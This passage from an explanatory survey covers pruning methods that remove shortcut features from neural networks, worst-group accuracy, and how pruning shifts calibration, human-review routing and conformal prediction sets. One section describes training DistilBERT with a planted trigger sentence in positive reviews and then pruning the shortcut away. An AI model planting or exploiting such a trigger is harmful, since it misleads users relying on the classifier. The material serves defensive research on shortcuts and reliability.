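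### A shortcut hidden from the user

Linhardt and colleagues address the situation described earlier, in which a classifier that relies on the copyright tag looks sound on clean pictures. The user has downloaded the classifier and has only a few hundred pictures per class, none with a tag. Most repair methods can't help because they require someone to find the shortcut first.

Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation, weakens the parts of the network that the user's pictures haven't tested. It gives each weight two aims. The weight's contribution to the attribution maps of the clean pictures should change as little as possible, and the weight itself should be small, so that the network responds less to anything the user hasn't checked. In simplified form, the new weight w minimises

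E[a²] · (w − w_old)² + λ · w²

Here a is the activation of the unit that feeds the weight, E[a²] is the average of its square over the clean pictures, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = c · w_old, with c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

The factor c is the same for every weight that leaves a unit, so the software can simply multiply the unit's activation by c.

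In this invented example, λ is 0.1 and two units feed the "horse" score, each with a weight of 1. The last three columns are for a picture of a cat with a copyright tag:

| Unit | E[a²] on clean pictures | c | Activation | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse shape | 4 | 0.976 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Copyright tag | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The "horse" score falls from 3.5 to 0.49. If the "cat" score is about 2, the prediction changes from "horse" to "cat". On an ordinary horse picture, the shape unit keeps 97.6% of its influence and the prediction stays the same. A tag unit that is almost inactive on clean pictures, with an E[a²] of 0.01, would get a c of 0.09 and keep a little of its influence.

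### When one unit serves two purposes

Scaling each unit separately fails if the same units respond to both the horse and the tag. Suppose two units have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on three clean pictures, and the tag raises the first unit's activation by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. Both units are active on clean data, so both keep nearly all their influence and the tag's effect remains.

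A second version of the method first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds combinations of units that vary together, and then scales those combinations instead of the individual units. On the clean pictures, the two units always rise and fall together. The combination "first up, second down" never occurs, so the software gives it a c of 0. A tagged picture with activations of (3, 1) differs from the clean average of (2, 2) only in that combination, so the scaling returns it to (2, 2).

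Linhardt and colleagues compared the simple and PCA versions on handwritten digits, using four shortcuts for the digit 8. The simple version worked when the shortcut was a few bright pixels in a corner, but lost accuracy when the shortcut was blur, a missing lower half or a colour shift. The PCA version kept high accuracy on all four.

### Clean and poisoned test data

To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers "poison" the test data by adding the cue to every item of every class. The cue then gives no information about the class, and a model that ignores it should score about the same as on clean data.

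In one test, they trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive training reviews. They then applied the PCA version with 2,000 reviews that lacked the sentence:

| Model | Accuracy, clean reviews (%) | Accuracy, sentence added to all reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
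| Original | 92.4 | 50.0 |
| After pruning | 90.1 | 88.8 |

The original model's score falls to what it would get by calling every review positive. Pruning removes nearly all of this weakness but lowers the score on clean reviews by 2.3 points. The shortcut depended on the word "unrefined", which DistilBERT splits into pieces, one of which is "fine". When the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, no shortcut developed.

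The results for images varied more. On the digits with corner pixels, poisoning reduced the original network's accuracy by about 30% but barely affected the pruned networks. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear beside some ordinary moles, the PCA version was the only method that raised accuracy on poisoned images by more than ten points, though it didn't remove the shortcut completely. Retraining the whole network on clean photographs barely changed its accuracy on poisoned ones, so new data without a cue may not be enough to stop a network from using it. For mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame around the picture, no method improved on the original network.

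Pruning changed the networks' output scores comparatively little on clean images and often much more on poisoned ones, so the pruned networks differed from the originals mostly where the originals were wrong.

### When a silent unit is useful

The formula cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that happens to be missing from the clean sample. A unit that responds only to a rare tumour would be inactive on a sample of common cases, just as a unit that responds to tags is inactive on images of untagged horses, so the method would remove both.

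Linhardt and colleagues pruned a CelebA network that classifies people as blond or not. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. Pruning weakened this effect, and the network then correctly identified more blond men and more blond people with neckties or goatees. But it identified fewer blond people in hats or in blurry pictures. The researchers think the original network had relied on weakly related cues, such as make-up, when the hair wasn't clearly visible. The clean sample probably contained few such pictures, so pruning removed cues that had been helping.

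Small samples make this problem worse. With as few as 25 pictures per class, pruning often still protected the network against poisoning, but accuracy on clean pictures tended to fall because the sample didn't cover all the features the network needed. A user can reduce the risk by including important rare cases in the sample and by watching for inputs where the original and pruned networks disagree.

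Choosing λ is also partly guesswork, because the user can measure how much accuracy pruning loses but not how much it helps. The researchers used the strongest pruning that kept clean accuracy within 5% of the original network's. This was too strong for the digits, where it lowered accuracy by about 4%, although pruning only as far as accuracy stayed unchanged would have removed the shortcut.

### Worst-group accuracy

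When researchers know the shortcut, they can measure reliance on it more directly. They divide the test data into groups by class and cue and report the lowest accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of accuracy(g)

A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report these test accuracies (in per cent) for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50:

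| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Waterbird | 57.0 | 96.3 |

Worst-group accuracy is 35.7%. If 95% of the test pictures had the usual background, average accuracy would still be about 94%. Inherent difficulty is less likely to explain the low worst-group score here than in most datasets, because the groups in each row differ mainly in their backgrounds.

### Contrastive weight pruning

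An ordinary pruning algorithm tends to keep a shortcut that works on its training data. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple classifier that has one reliable feature, which always matches the label, and many shortcut features, each of which matches it with probability p. In the paper's upper bound on the training error, the benefit of keeping a shortcut weight is proportional to 2p − 1. This factor is 0.9 if the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, and zero if it matches only half the time. Adding counterexamples to the data, such as landbirds on water, brings p closer to a half and reduces this benefit.

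Their method therefore looks for counterexamples first:

1. Train a separate network in a way that exaggerates its reliance on easy cues. The training images it gets wrong are probably counterexamples.
2. Freeze the weights of the main network and learn a probability of keeping each one. The training penalises keeping many weights and gives the suspected counterexamples extra influence. A contrastive loss, which compares the network's internal representations of different images, also draws counterexamples closer to other images of their class.
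3. Remove the weights whose probability is below a half, and train the rest further with the same losses.

The method needs class labels but no labels for the cue. For hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, the results were:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 97.8 | 47.0 |
| Trained further with the new losses, not pruned | 95.9 | 67.9 |
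| Pruned and trained further | 94.5 | 79.3 |

Pruning accounts for about 11 points of the improvement, and the new losses for the other 21.

An experiment with coloured digits supports the theory. Colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images but not in the test set. The dense network scored 62.4%, and a network pruned with an ordinary training loss did no better, at 61.0%. Contrastive weight pruning reached 93.4%.

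The method's accuracy depends on how well it finds counterexamples. On a set of corrupted photographs, 86% of the images it selected were real counterexamples, and accuracy was 41.6%. With a simpler way of selecting them, only 20% were real and accuracy fell to 36.2%, still above the dense network's 28.0%.

### Finding groups without errors

A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few errors that can be used to find counterexamples to a shortcut. PRUSC, the method in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), instead groups the training images into eight clusters by the similarity of their activations just before the output layer. In a CelebA network trained only to predict hair colour, about 97% of the images matched the most common sex in their cluster, so the clusters reveal the shortcut without sex labels.

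PRUSC then selects about a tenth of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. It includes any that ended up in a cluster dominated by another class, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. On this subset it learns which weights to keep, again with a contrastive loss. For an image with representation z, the loss is

−Σ log( exp(z · z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z · z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z · z⁻/τ)) )

Here z⁺ stands for images of the same class in other clusters, z⁻ stands for images in the same cluster, whatever their class, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as z becomes more similar to z⁺ and less similar to z⁻. For example, it might move a blond woman closer to a blond man and further from other blond women. This makes it harder for the network to group people by sex. The network then goes through a few rounds of ordinary training on the subset.

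The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the last row, researchers used labels for the cue to balance the data, then retrained only the output layer.

| Method | CelebA | Skin lesions | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90.1 / 49.7 | 86.9 / 34.4 | 91.5 / 74.9 |
| Contrastive weight pruning | 88.9 / 73.2 | 86.4 / 45.1 | 82.2 / 66.4 |
| PRUSC | 91.0 / 89.7 | 86.1 / 75.1 | 89.4 / 82.5 |
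| Output layer retrained, with cue labels | 91.3 / 88.3 | 87.4 / 77.7 | 93.7 / 91.5 |

The most striking result is on skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, so the researchers pasted patches beside malignant ones to create a test group. PRUSC more than doubled accuracy on this group without using any such images in training.

In tests by Le and colleagues, contrastive weight pruning did worse than the dense network on Waterbirds. The dense network had a training accuracy of about 99%, so they had to use earlier versions of it to find enough errors. They may also have tuned contrastive weight pruning less carefully than their own method.

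They then tested the parts of PRUSC separately on CelebA, using a smaller network:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pruning, no further training | 89.6 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary pruning, then training on the subset | 91.5 | 41.8 |
| No pruning, training on the subset | 87.9 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive pruning, then training on the subset (PRUSC) | 90.1 | 89.6 |

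As with the previous method, pruning adds about 11 points to what further training achieves alone. Le and colleagues conclude that a dense network already contains a smaller network free of shortcuts. The first row does not fit that claim well, because the smaller network does no better on the worst group until its weights change. The second row suggests that ordinary pruning can remove features the network needs to recover from a shortcut, since the same training helps far less after ordinary pruning.

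The result also depends on how people are grouped. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.5% to 88.9% when the researchers grouped people by sex, but fell from 88.2% to 82.0% when they grouped the same people by whether they looked young.

### Choosing how much to prune

Le and colleagues also varied the share of weights that PRUSC removes from the CelebA network. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70%, then fell. Worst-group accuracy varied much more. It was highest at around 40–50% and also fell beyond 70%.

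A developer who chose the sparsity by average accuracy could therefore end up with a network that relies heavily on the shortcut. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires labels for the cue, at least on a small test set. A method that trains without these labels may still need some to decide how far to prune.

### Neurons that memorise exceptions

You and colleagues suggest that networks handle the rare groups partly by memorising their training examples, and that a few neurons do most of this work. They set the channels with the largest weights in the Waterbirds network to zero and measured how far accuracy moved, in percentage points:

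| Group | Training accuracy before (%) | Training change, 1 channel | Test change, 1 channel | Training change, 3 channels | Test change, 3 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | 47.8 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Removing one channel changes accuracy most in the rare groups, and more on the training set than on the test set, as expected if the channel stores particular examples. The pattern is less clear when three channels are removed, because accuracy on landbirds on water then changes more on the test set. The rare groups in Waterbirds are also small. Only 56 training pictures show waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.7 points in that group is six pictures. The network also got more than half of the landbirds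 on water wrong in training, so it had hardly memorised them.

Removing these neurons doesn't repair the network, because test accuracy on the rare groups barely moves. You and colleagues instead use pruning as a training aid. At the start of each round, they make a copy of the network without the 0.01% of neurons that have the largest weights or gradients. They then train the full network to represent each image much as the pruned copy does, which discourages it from relying on those few neurons. The final network is not pruned. The table gives its worst-group accuracy in per cent:

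| Network and data | Ordinary training | Copy pruned by gradient | Copy pruned by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 | 52.8 |

(It is unclear why the ordinary ResNet-50 does so much better on Waterbirds here than the 35.7% in the earlier table. In both cases, the researchers kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, which requires labels for the cue.)

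The gains are large but sensitive to the settings. On Waterbirds, 20 rounds of the extra training raised worst-group accuracy to 80.9%, while 10 rounds lowered it to 55.0%. Comparing the method with one that removes random neurons from the copy would help show whether the choice of neurons matters or whether any slightly damaged copy would work.

### Why the same operation can help or harm

Du and colleagues found that pruned BERT models did worse where word overlap misleads, whereas the methods in this section make networks less dependent on a cue. The difference lies in how they choose weights and on which data:

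| Method | What decides which weights go | Data behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Small size | Ordinary training data, which shaped the weights |
| Exposure minimisation | Little activity in the unit that feeds them | Clean examples without the cue |
| Contrastive weight pruning | Little use for classifying, with extra influence for counterexamples | Training data and suspected counterexamples |
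| PRUSC | Little use for classifying, or a tendency to group images by the cue | A class-balanced subset that includes exceptions |

The choice of calibration data can matter more than the scoring formula. Wanda scores a weight by its size times the norm of its input, and the square of that norm, divided by the number of samples, is the E[a²] of exposure minimisation. If Wanda were calibrated on the user's untagged horse pictures, the tag unit would be silent, so its weights would score zero and be removed first. Wanda might well keep those weights if the data included tagged horses. However, Wanda removes a fixed share of the weights, so it could also remove useful ones.

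The same applies to methods that prune by relevance, the score behind some attribution maps. In *Pruning by Explaining* (2021), Yeom and colleagues remove the units that contribute least to the predictions on a set of sample images. A tag unit has little relevance for untagged pictures but a lot for tagged ones.

Training also affects whether a network can be both small and free of shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with larger learning rates tended to rely less on shortcuts and to keep more of their accuracy when pruned. They measured accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class, so a network couldn't do well by keeping only the shortcut.

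Pruning by activity can't remove a shortcut that is present throughout the user's data. In the BERT models that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, the heads that detect word overlap are useful on most sentence pairs, while those that recognise exceptions matter on only a few. Exposure minimisation with ordinary MNLI pairs as the clean sample would probably spare the overlap heads and weaken the others, as pruning for size already does.

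## Calibration and fixed confidence thresholds

Pruning can change a model's confidence without changing its answers, which matters for systems that accept confident answers automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer. Calibration measures show whether confidence matches accuracy on average, but even when a pruned model does well on them, the system can send different inputs to review than it did before pruning.

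### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the mismatch, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in band b − mean confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. An invented example with 100 answers:

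| Confidence band | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.05.

A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence helps to find errors. Suppose model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. Model B gives half its answers 0.95 and the other half 0.65, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but only B's confidence helps a reviewer decide which answers to check. Two other measures reward this:

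Brier score = average of Σ_y (p_y − t_y)²

negative log-likelihood = average of −log p_correct

Here p_y is the probability of answer y, and t_y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If each question has two possible answers, A has a Brier score of 0.32 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.50, while B has 0.275 and 0.42. Both measures also change when confidence changes on a single input. When the probability of "horse" fell from 0.66 to 0.49 in the earlier example, the Brier score for that picture rose from 0.18 to 0.41, although the prediction was still correct.

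None of these measures shows whether a model is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 whenever it detects a copyright tag, and 95 of the 100 tagged test pictures show horses. Its calibration on those pictures is perfect. If someone pastes the tag onto 100 pictures of cars, the classifier will still give "horse" a probability of 0.95 and be wrong every time.

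### How pruning changes calibration

Early work on calibration and pruning mostly tried to improve sparse networks through training. In *Calibrate and Prune*, Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) calibrated the dense network's confidence during training, before choosing which weights to keep. The resulting lottery tickets performed better than ordinary ones, even though the retraining started from the same initial values. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lei and colleagues as further evidence that calibration-aware training makes sparse networks more reliable. Kim also cites Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), who pruned image networks after training and found trade-offs between calibration and robustness to image corruption. Their direction could depend on the architecture and the pruning recipe.

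Kim's own results on CIFAR-10 also point both ways. The table compares lottery tickets, retrained for 200 passes through the data, with their dense networks. Accuracy and ECE changes are in percentage points:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50% | +0.01 | −0.30 | −0.013 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | −0.16 | −0.01 | +0.004 |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 80% | −1.17 | +0.71 | +0.055 |

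Calibration improved slightly in the first case and got worse in the last, where the network also lost the most accuracy. In language models, Tropeano and colleagues found that removing attention layers often worsened calibration while accuracy held steady. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, by Zhong, Wang and colleagues, reports higher calibration error in language models with quantized weights.

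The findings are mixed partly because the same change in confidence can improve calibration in one model and worsen it in another. Suppose pruning lowers average confidence by six points and leaves accuracy at 80%. A model that started at 90% confidence drops to 84%, closer to its accuracy, while one that started at 80% drops to 74% and becomes underconfident. Retraining can also change confidence, so a result for a retrained lottery ticket is weak evidence about a language model pruned in one shot.

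### What temperature scaling can repair

If a pruned model is generally too confident or not confident enough, a developer can correct it with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant T before the softmax:

p_y = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

With T = 2, the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the horse example give "horse" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.66. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses T to minimise negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

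A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others. Suppose a pruned model has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy on daytime photographs, but 60% confidence and 70% accuracy on night-time ones. Raising the temperature lowers confidence on both, which improves calibration on the daytime photographs but worsens it on the night-time ones. Temperature scaling also can't restore a distinction between two labels that the pruned model no longer makes.

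### Replacing a model behind a fixed threshold

In Kim's main experiment, a company sets a confidence threshold τ for its dense model so that the least confident 10% of validation inputs go to review. It then replaces the dense model with a pruned model of similar accuracy and keeps τ. An input counts as a routing change if the system accepts it with one model and sends it to review with the other.

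Kim tested several kinds of sparse network, but those in the table below are all lottery tickets, retrained from their starting values after one round of pruning. For the networks pretrained on other images (ConvNeXt and ViT here), the starting values are the pretrained ones. All figures are in per cent:

| Network and data | Sparsity | Dense accuracy | Ticket accuracy | Changed predictions | Routing changes |
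|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Imagenette | 50 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| ViT-Tiny, Imagenette | 50 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, flowers | 50 | 98.5 | 98.2 | – | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, aircraft | 50 | 85.2 | 84.3 | – | 7.9 |

Routing changed more often than predictions wherever the table gives both. The ConvNeXt ticket on Imagenette was more accurate than its dense network but had the most routing changes.

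These rates are high for a system that reviews only a tenth of its inputs. If the pruned model also sends 10% to review, a rate of 8.5% means that about 4.2% of all inputs leave the review queue and another 4.2% join it. Reviewers would no longer see about 42% of the cases they saw before. By comparison, choosing the 10% at random would change 18% of decisions. The actual turnover may differ, because Kim's published rates combine inputs that leave the queue with inputs that join it.

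### Why identical labels don't guarantee identical decisions

Two inputs are enough to show the problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.70:

| Input | Prediction of both models | Dense confidence | Dense decision | Pruned confidence | Pruned decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | horse | 0.72 | accept | 0.68 | review |
| Picture 2 | car | 0.66 | review | 0.74 | accept |

Prediction stability is 100% and half the pictures still go to review, but both decisions have changed.

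Kim proves that, for any share between 0 and 100%, a model could give the dense model's label on every input and still change exactly that share of decisions. The proof keeps each label and moves its confidence above or below the threshold as required. Matching labels therefore don't limit how many decisions can change, but the result doesn't predict how often they will change in practice.

A second result limits the number of changes. Let D be the dense model's confidence minus τ, and let Δ be the change in confidence after pruning. For any positive distance ε,

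routing changes ≤ share of inputs with |D| ≤ ε + share of inputs with |Δ| > ε

Pruning can move an input across the threshold only if the input's confidence was close to the threshold or changed by a large amount. For example, if 6% of inputs lie within ε = 0.05 of the threshold and pruning changes confidence by more than ε on 4% of inputs, at most 10% of decisions can change. A larger ε raises the first share and lowers the second, so a developer can try several values and use the smallest total as the bound.

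For small changes, Kim also derives an approximate rate:

routing changes ≈ ρ · d

Here ρ is the density of inputs at the threshold and d is the average size of the confidence change there. If 2% of inputs lie in each 0.01 of confidence near the threshold, ρ is 2, and an average change of 0.04 alters about 8% of routing decisions. Fewer decisions would therefore change if the threshold were in a range with few inputs.

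### How much of the change comes from pruning

Kim didn't retrain a dense network for comparison, so the 7–10% includes an unknown amount of ordinary variation between training runs. That amount may be large, because the CIFAR-10 tickets changed 4.5–4.8% of predictions, less than the 5.7% churn Bhojanapalli and colleagues found between separately trained dense networks on the same dataset. Retraining the dense model might well cause as many routing changes as replacing it with a lottery ticket.

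A further test at 80% sparsity supports this explanation. Kim compared networks that went through a full training run with networks that kept the dense model's trained weights and received only gentle fine-tuning after pruning. RigL trains a sparse network from the start and repeatedly replaces some of its connections. All figures are in per cent:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Routing changes |
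|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 94.7 | – | – |
| Lottery ticket | 94.5 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| RigL | 94.5 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Magnitude pruning in one step, fine-tuned | 94.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Magnitude pruning in stages, fine-tuned | 94.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

All four sparse networks have the same share of weights removed and almost the same accuracy, but the fine-tuned ones have less than half as many routing changes as the others. Removing 80% of the weights therefore doesn't by itself require 8% of decisions to change.

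However, fine-tuning isn't always safer. With a higher learning rate, one-step magnitude pruning changed 6.9% of decisions at the same sparsity. On Imagenette, it changed 11.7% for ConvNeXt and 11.0% for ViT, more than the lottery tickets did.

### Corrupted images and a combined distance

Kim also tested lottery tickets on corrupted images. The CIFAR-10 tests below used noise and changes in brightness and contrast, while the others used only noise:

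| Network and data | Sparsity | Change on clean images (points) | Dense, corrupted (%) | Ticket, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | +0.01 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80% | −0.16 | 65.7 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | −1.24 | 65.7 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 80% | −0.07 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| WideResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 80% | −1.17 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
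| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 50% | −0.64 | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Tiny, Imagenette | 50% | −0.28 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Imagenette | 50% | +0.45 | 96.6 | 97.3 |

Seven of the eight changes on corrupted images have the same sign as the change on clean images but are larger, in three cases by more than a point. The exception, the ResNet-34 ticket, gained on corrupted images but lost slightly on clean ones. Clean accuracy can therefore understate a loss on corrupted images, but pruning doesn't always cause one.

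Kim combined calibration, routing, corruption accuracy and other behaviour into one measure of distance from the dense model. In a CIFAR-10 test at 80% sparsity, choosing the closest pruned candidate with similar accuracy lowered that distance from 0.78 to 0.70, but routing changes barely changed, going from 8.47% to 8.54%. A developer who cares mainly about routing should choose a model by its routing changes rather than by the combined distance.

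### How conformal prediction sets work

Instead of accepting or reviewing a single answer, a system can return a set of plausible answers. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. To aim for 80% with nine labelled examples, a developer would:

1. Fix the model, and use examples that played no part in training or pruning it.
2. Score each example by one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
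3. Take the score at position k = (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up if necessary. With n = 9, k is 8 and the cutoff is 0.65.
4. For a new input, include every answer with a score of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 0.35.

A picture with probabilities of 0.66 for "horse", 0.24 for "car" and 0.10 for "boat" gets the set {horse}. If the probabilities are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, the set is {horse, car}.

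The guarantee comes from ranking the new input's score together with the scores of the nine examples. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. The set misses the correct answer only if that score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens at most 20% of the time.

This argument works for any fixed model, including a badly pruned one. A worse model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct answer), so set size measures how useful the model's probabilities are.

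### Set sizes in pruned language models

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*, measured set sizes for 12 language models on five tasks with six answer options. They calculated a new cutoff for every compressed model, aiming for 90% coverage. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by average set size. The pruned models are at 50% sparsity, and the last column is a 4-bit quantization method, AWQ:

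| Model | Dense | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.1 / 3.09 | 31.1 / 3.58 | 34.1 / 3.48 | 25.0 / 4.55 | 43.2 / 3.19 |
| Llama-2 70B | 72.5 / 2.17 | 66.6 / 2.42 | 65.3 / 2.44 | 60.6 / 2.73 | 73.2 / 2.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.3 / 2.45 | 43.7 / 2.94 | 47.3 / 3.01 | 25.8 / 4.18 | 67.6 / 2.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.4 / 2.68 | 63.4 / 2.83 | 64.1 / 2.73 | 29.8 / 3.54 | 69.6 / 2.68 |

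Tong and colleagues conclude that compression often changes accuracy and uncertainty separately. The pruned models in the table are weak evidence of damage that accuracy doesn't reveal, because all of them lost nearly six points of accuracy or more. Set size is also no substitute for accuracy, since SparseGPT lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 6.3 points while the model's sets hardly grew.

At a milder 20% sparsity with Wanda, Llama-2 7B's accuracy at choosing dialogue replies barely changed (32.7% before pruning and 32.8% after), but its average prediction set grew from 3.26 to 3.48 answers with one of the two scoring rules. Coverage also rose slightly, from 91.0% to 91.8%, which accounts for part of the growth.

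Set size can also rise suddenly. As Tong and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1 8B with Wanda, its average set size on reading comprehension stayed between 1.13 and 1.19 up to 30% sparsity, then grew to 1.41 at 40% and 2.24 at 50%. Accuracy also fell sharply, from 81.1% at 40% sparsity to 61.8% at 50%, so a developer would have noticed this damage without measuring set sizes.

### Pruning to keep the sets small

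Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, try to choose weights so that the sets stay small. They add a second term to the importance score of an existing method such as Wanda or SparseGPT:

importance of weight j = (1 − λ) · ordinary score + λ · average of (w_j · ∂s/∂w_j)²

Here s is −log of the probability of the correct answer. The product w_j · ∂s/∂w_j estimates how much s would change if the weight were set to zero. Suppose one weight is 0.2 with a derivative of 3 and another is 0.8 with a derivative of 0.5. On a single example, their squared products are 0.36 and 0.16, so the second term favours keeping the smaller weight.

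The software first puts both terms on the same scale. It then tries λ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and chooses the one that gives the smallest sets, provided accuracy stays within two points of ordinary pruning. Finally, it calculates the cutoff on separate examples. The 90% coverage comes from this last step, not from the choice of weights.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 50% sparsity without retraining, as accuracy in per cent and average set size:

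| Dataset | Labels | SparseGPT | SparseGPT with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 34.7 / 10.1 | 36.6 / 8.6 |
| Banking77 (customer requests) | 77 | 32.7 / 36.7 | 35.1 / 32.1 |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 150 | 29.2 / 68.9 | 32.6 / 61.7 |

The sets are 10–15% smaller at the same coverage, but a list of 32 possible banking requests is still of little use. In a test on Llama-3-8B with DBpedia-14, the dense model's average set had 4.5 labels. Ordinary SparseGPT raised this to 8.9 and the new method to 7.2, so the added term avoided about two-fifths of the increase.

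Much of the gain comes from using labelled examples to choose which weights to prune, regardless of the exact formula. On DBpedia-14, Shihab and colleagues combined Wanda with an older gradient score and got sets averaging 9.2 labels, with 35.2% accuracy. Wanda with their basic term averaged 9.0 labels but had only 29.7% accuracy. A version that also considers wrong labels near the cutoff reduced the average to 8.4 labels, with 31.9% accuracy, but took 8.8 times as long as Wanda alone.

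### A new threshold or the old one

After replacing a model, a company can keep its old confidence threshold or set a new one. A new threshold can restore the average review rate and still change more individual decisions, as in this invented example with four inputs:

| Input | Dense confidence | Pruned confidence | Dense, threshold 0.65 | Pruned, threshold 0.65 | Pruned, threshold 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
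| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | accept | accept | accept |
| B | 0.90 | 0.91 | accept | accept | accept |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | accept | accept | review |
| D | 0.60 | 0.75 | review | accept | accept |

With the old threshold, nothing goes to review and one decision changes. Raising the threshold to 0.72 restores the review rate to one in four, but two decisions differ from the dense model's. No single threshold can restore the original decisions, because pruning has changed the order of C and D.

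Conformal prediction has the same limit. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 93% of 900 common inputs but only 63% of 100 rare ones. Average coverage is 90%, so a new cutoff can meet a 90% target while coverage for the rare group is far lower. The guarantee also depends on future inputs resembling the labelled examples.

Kim argues that replacing a model is no longer simple if the threshold changes, because the company may have to recheck its review capacity and accepted level of risk. This extra work doesn't justify preserving every old routing decision. If the purpose of review is to catch errors, people should check the answers the pruned model is likely to get wrong, even if the dense model was unsure about different ones. A routing change can therefore be an improvement. Kim's experiments don't measure whether the changes made outcomes better or worse.

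There is more reason to keep decisions unchanged when a regulator or customer has approved the handling of particular cases, or when other software depends on those decisions. Before switching models, a company can run both on recent inputs and count how many move from acceptance to review and how many move the other way. People should first examine a sample of the newly accepted inputs, because these skip a check they would previously have had, while newly reviewed inputs add work.

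## Robustness to changed inputs

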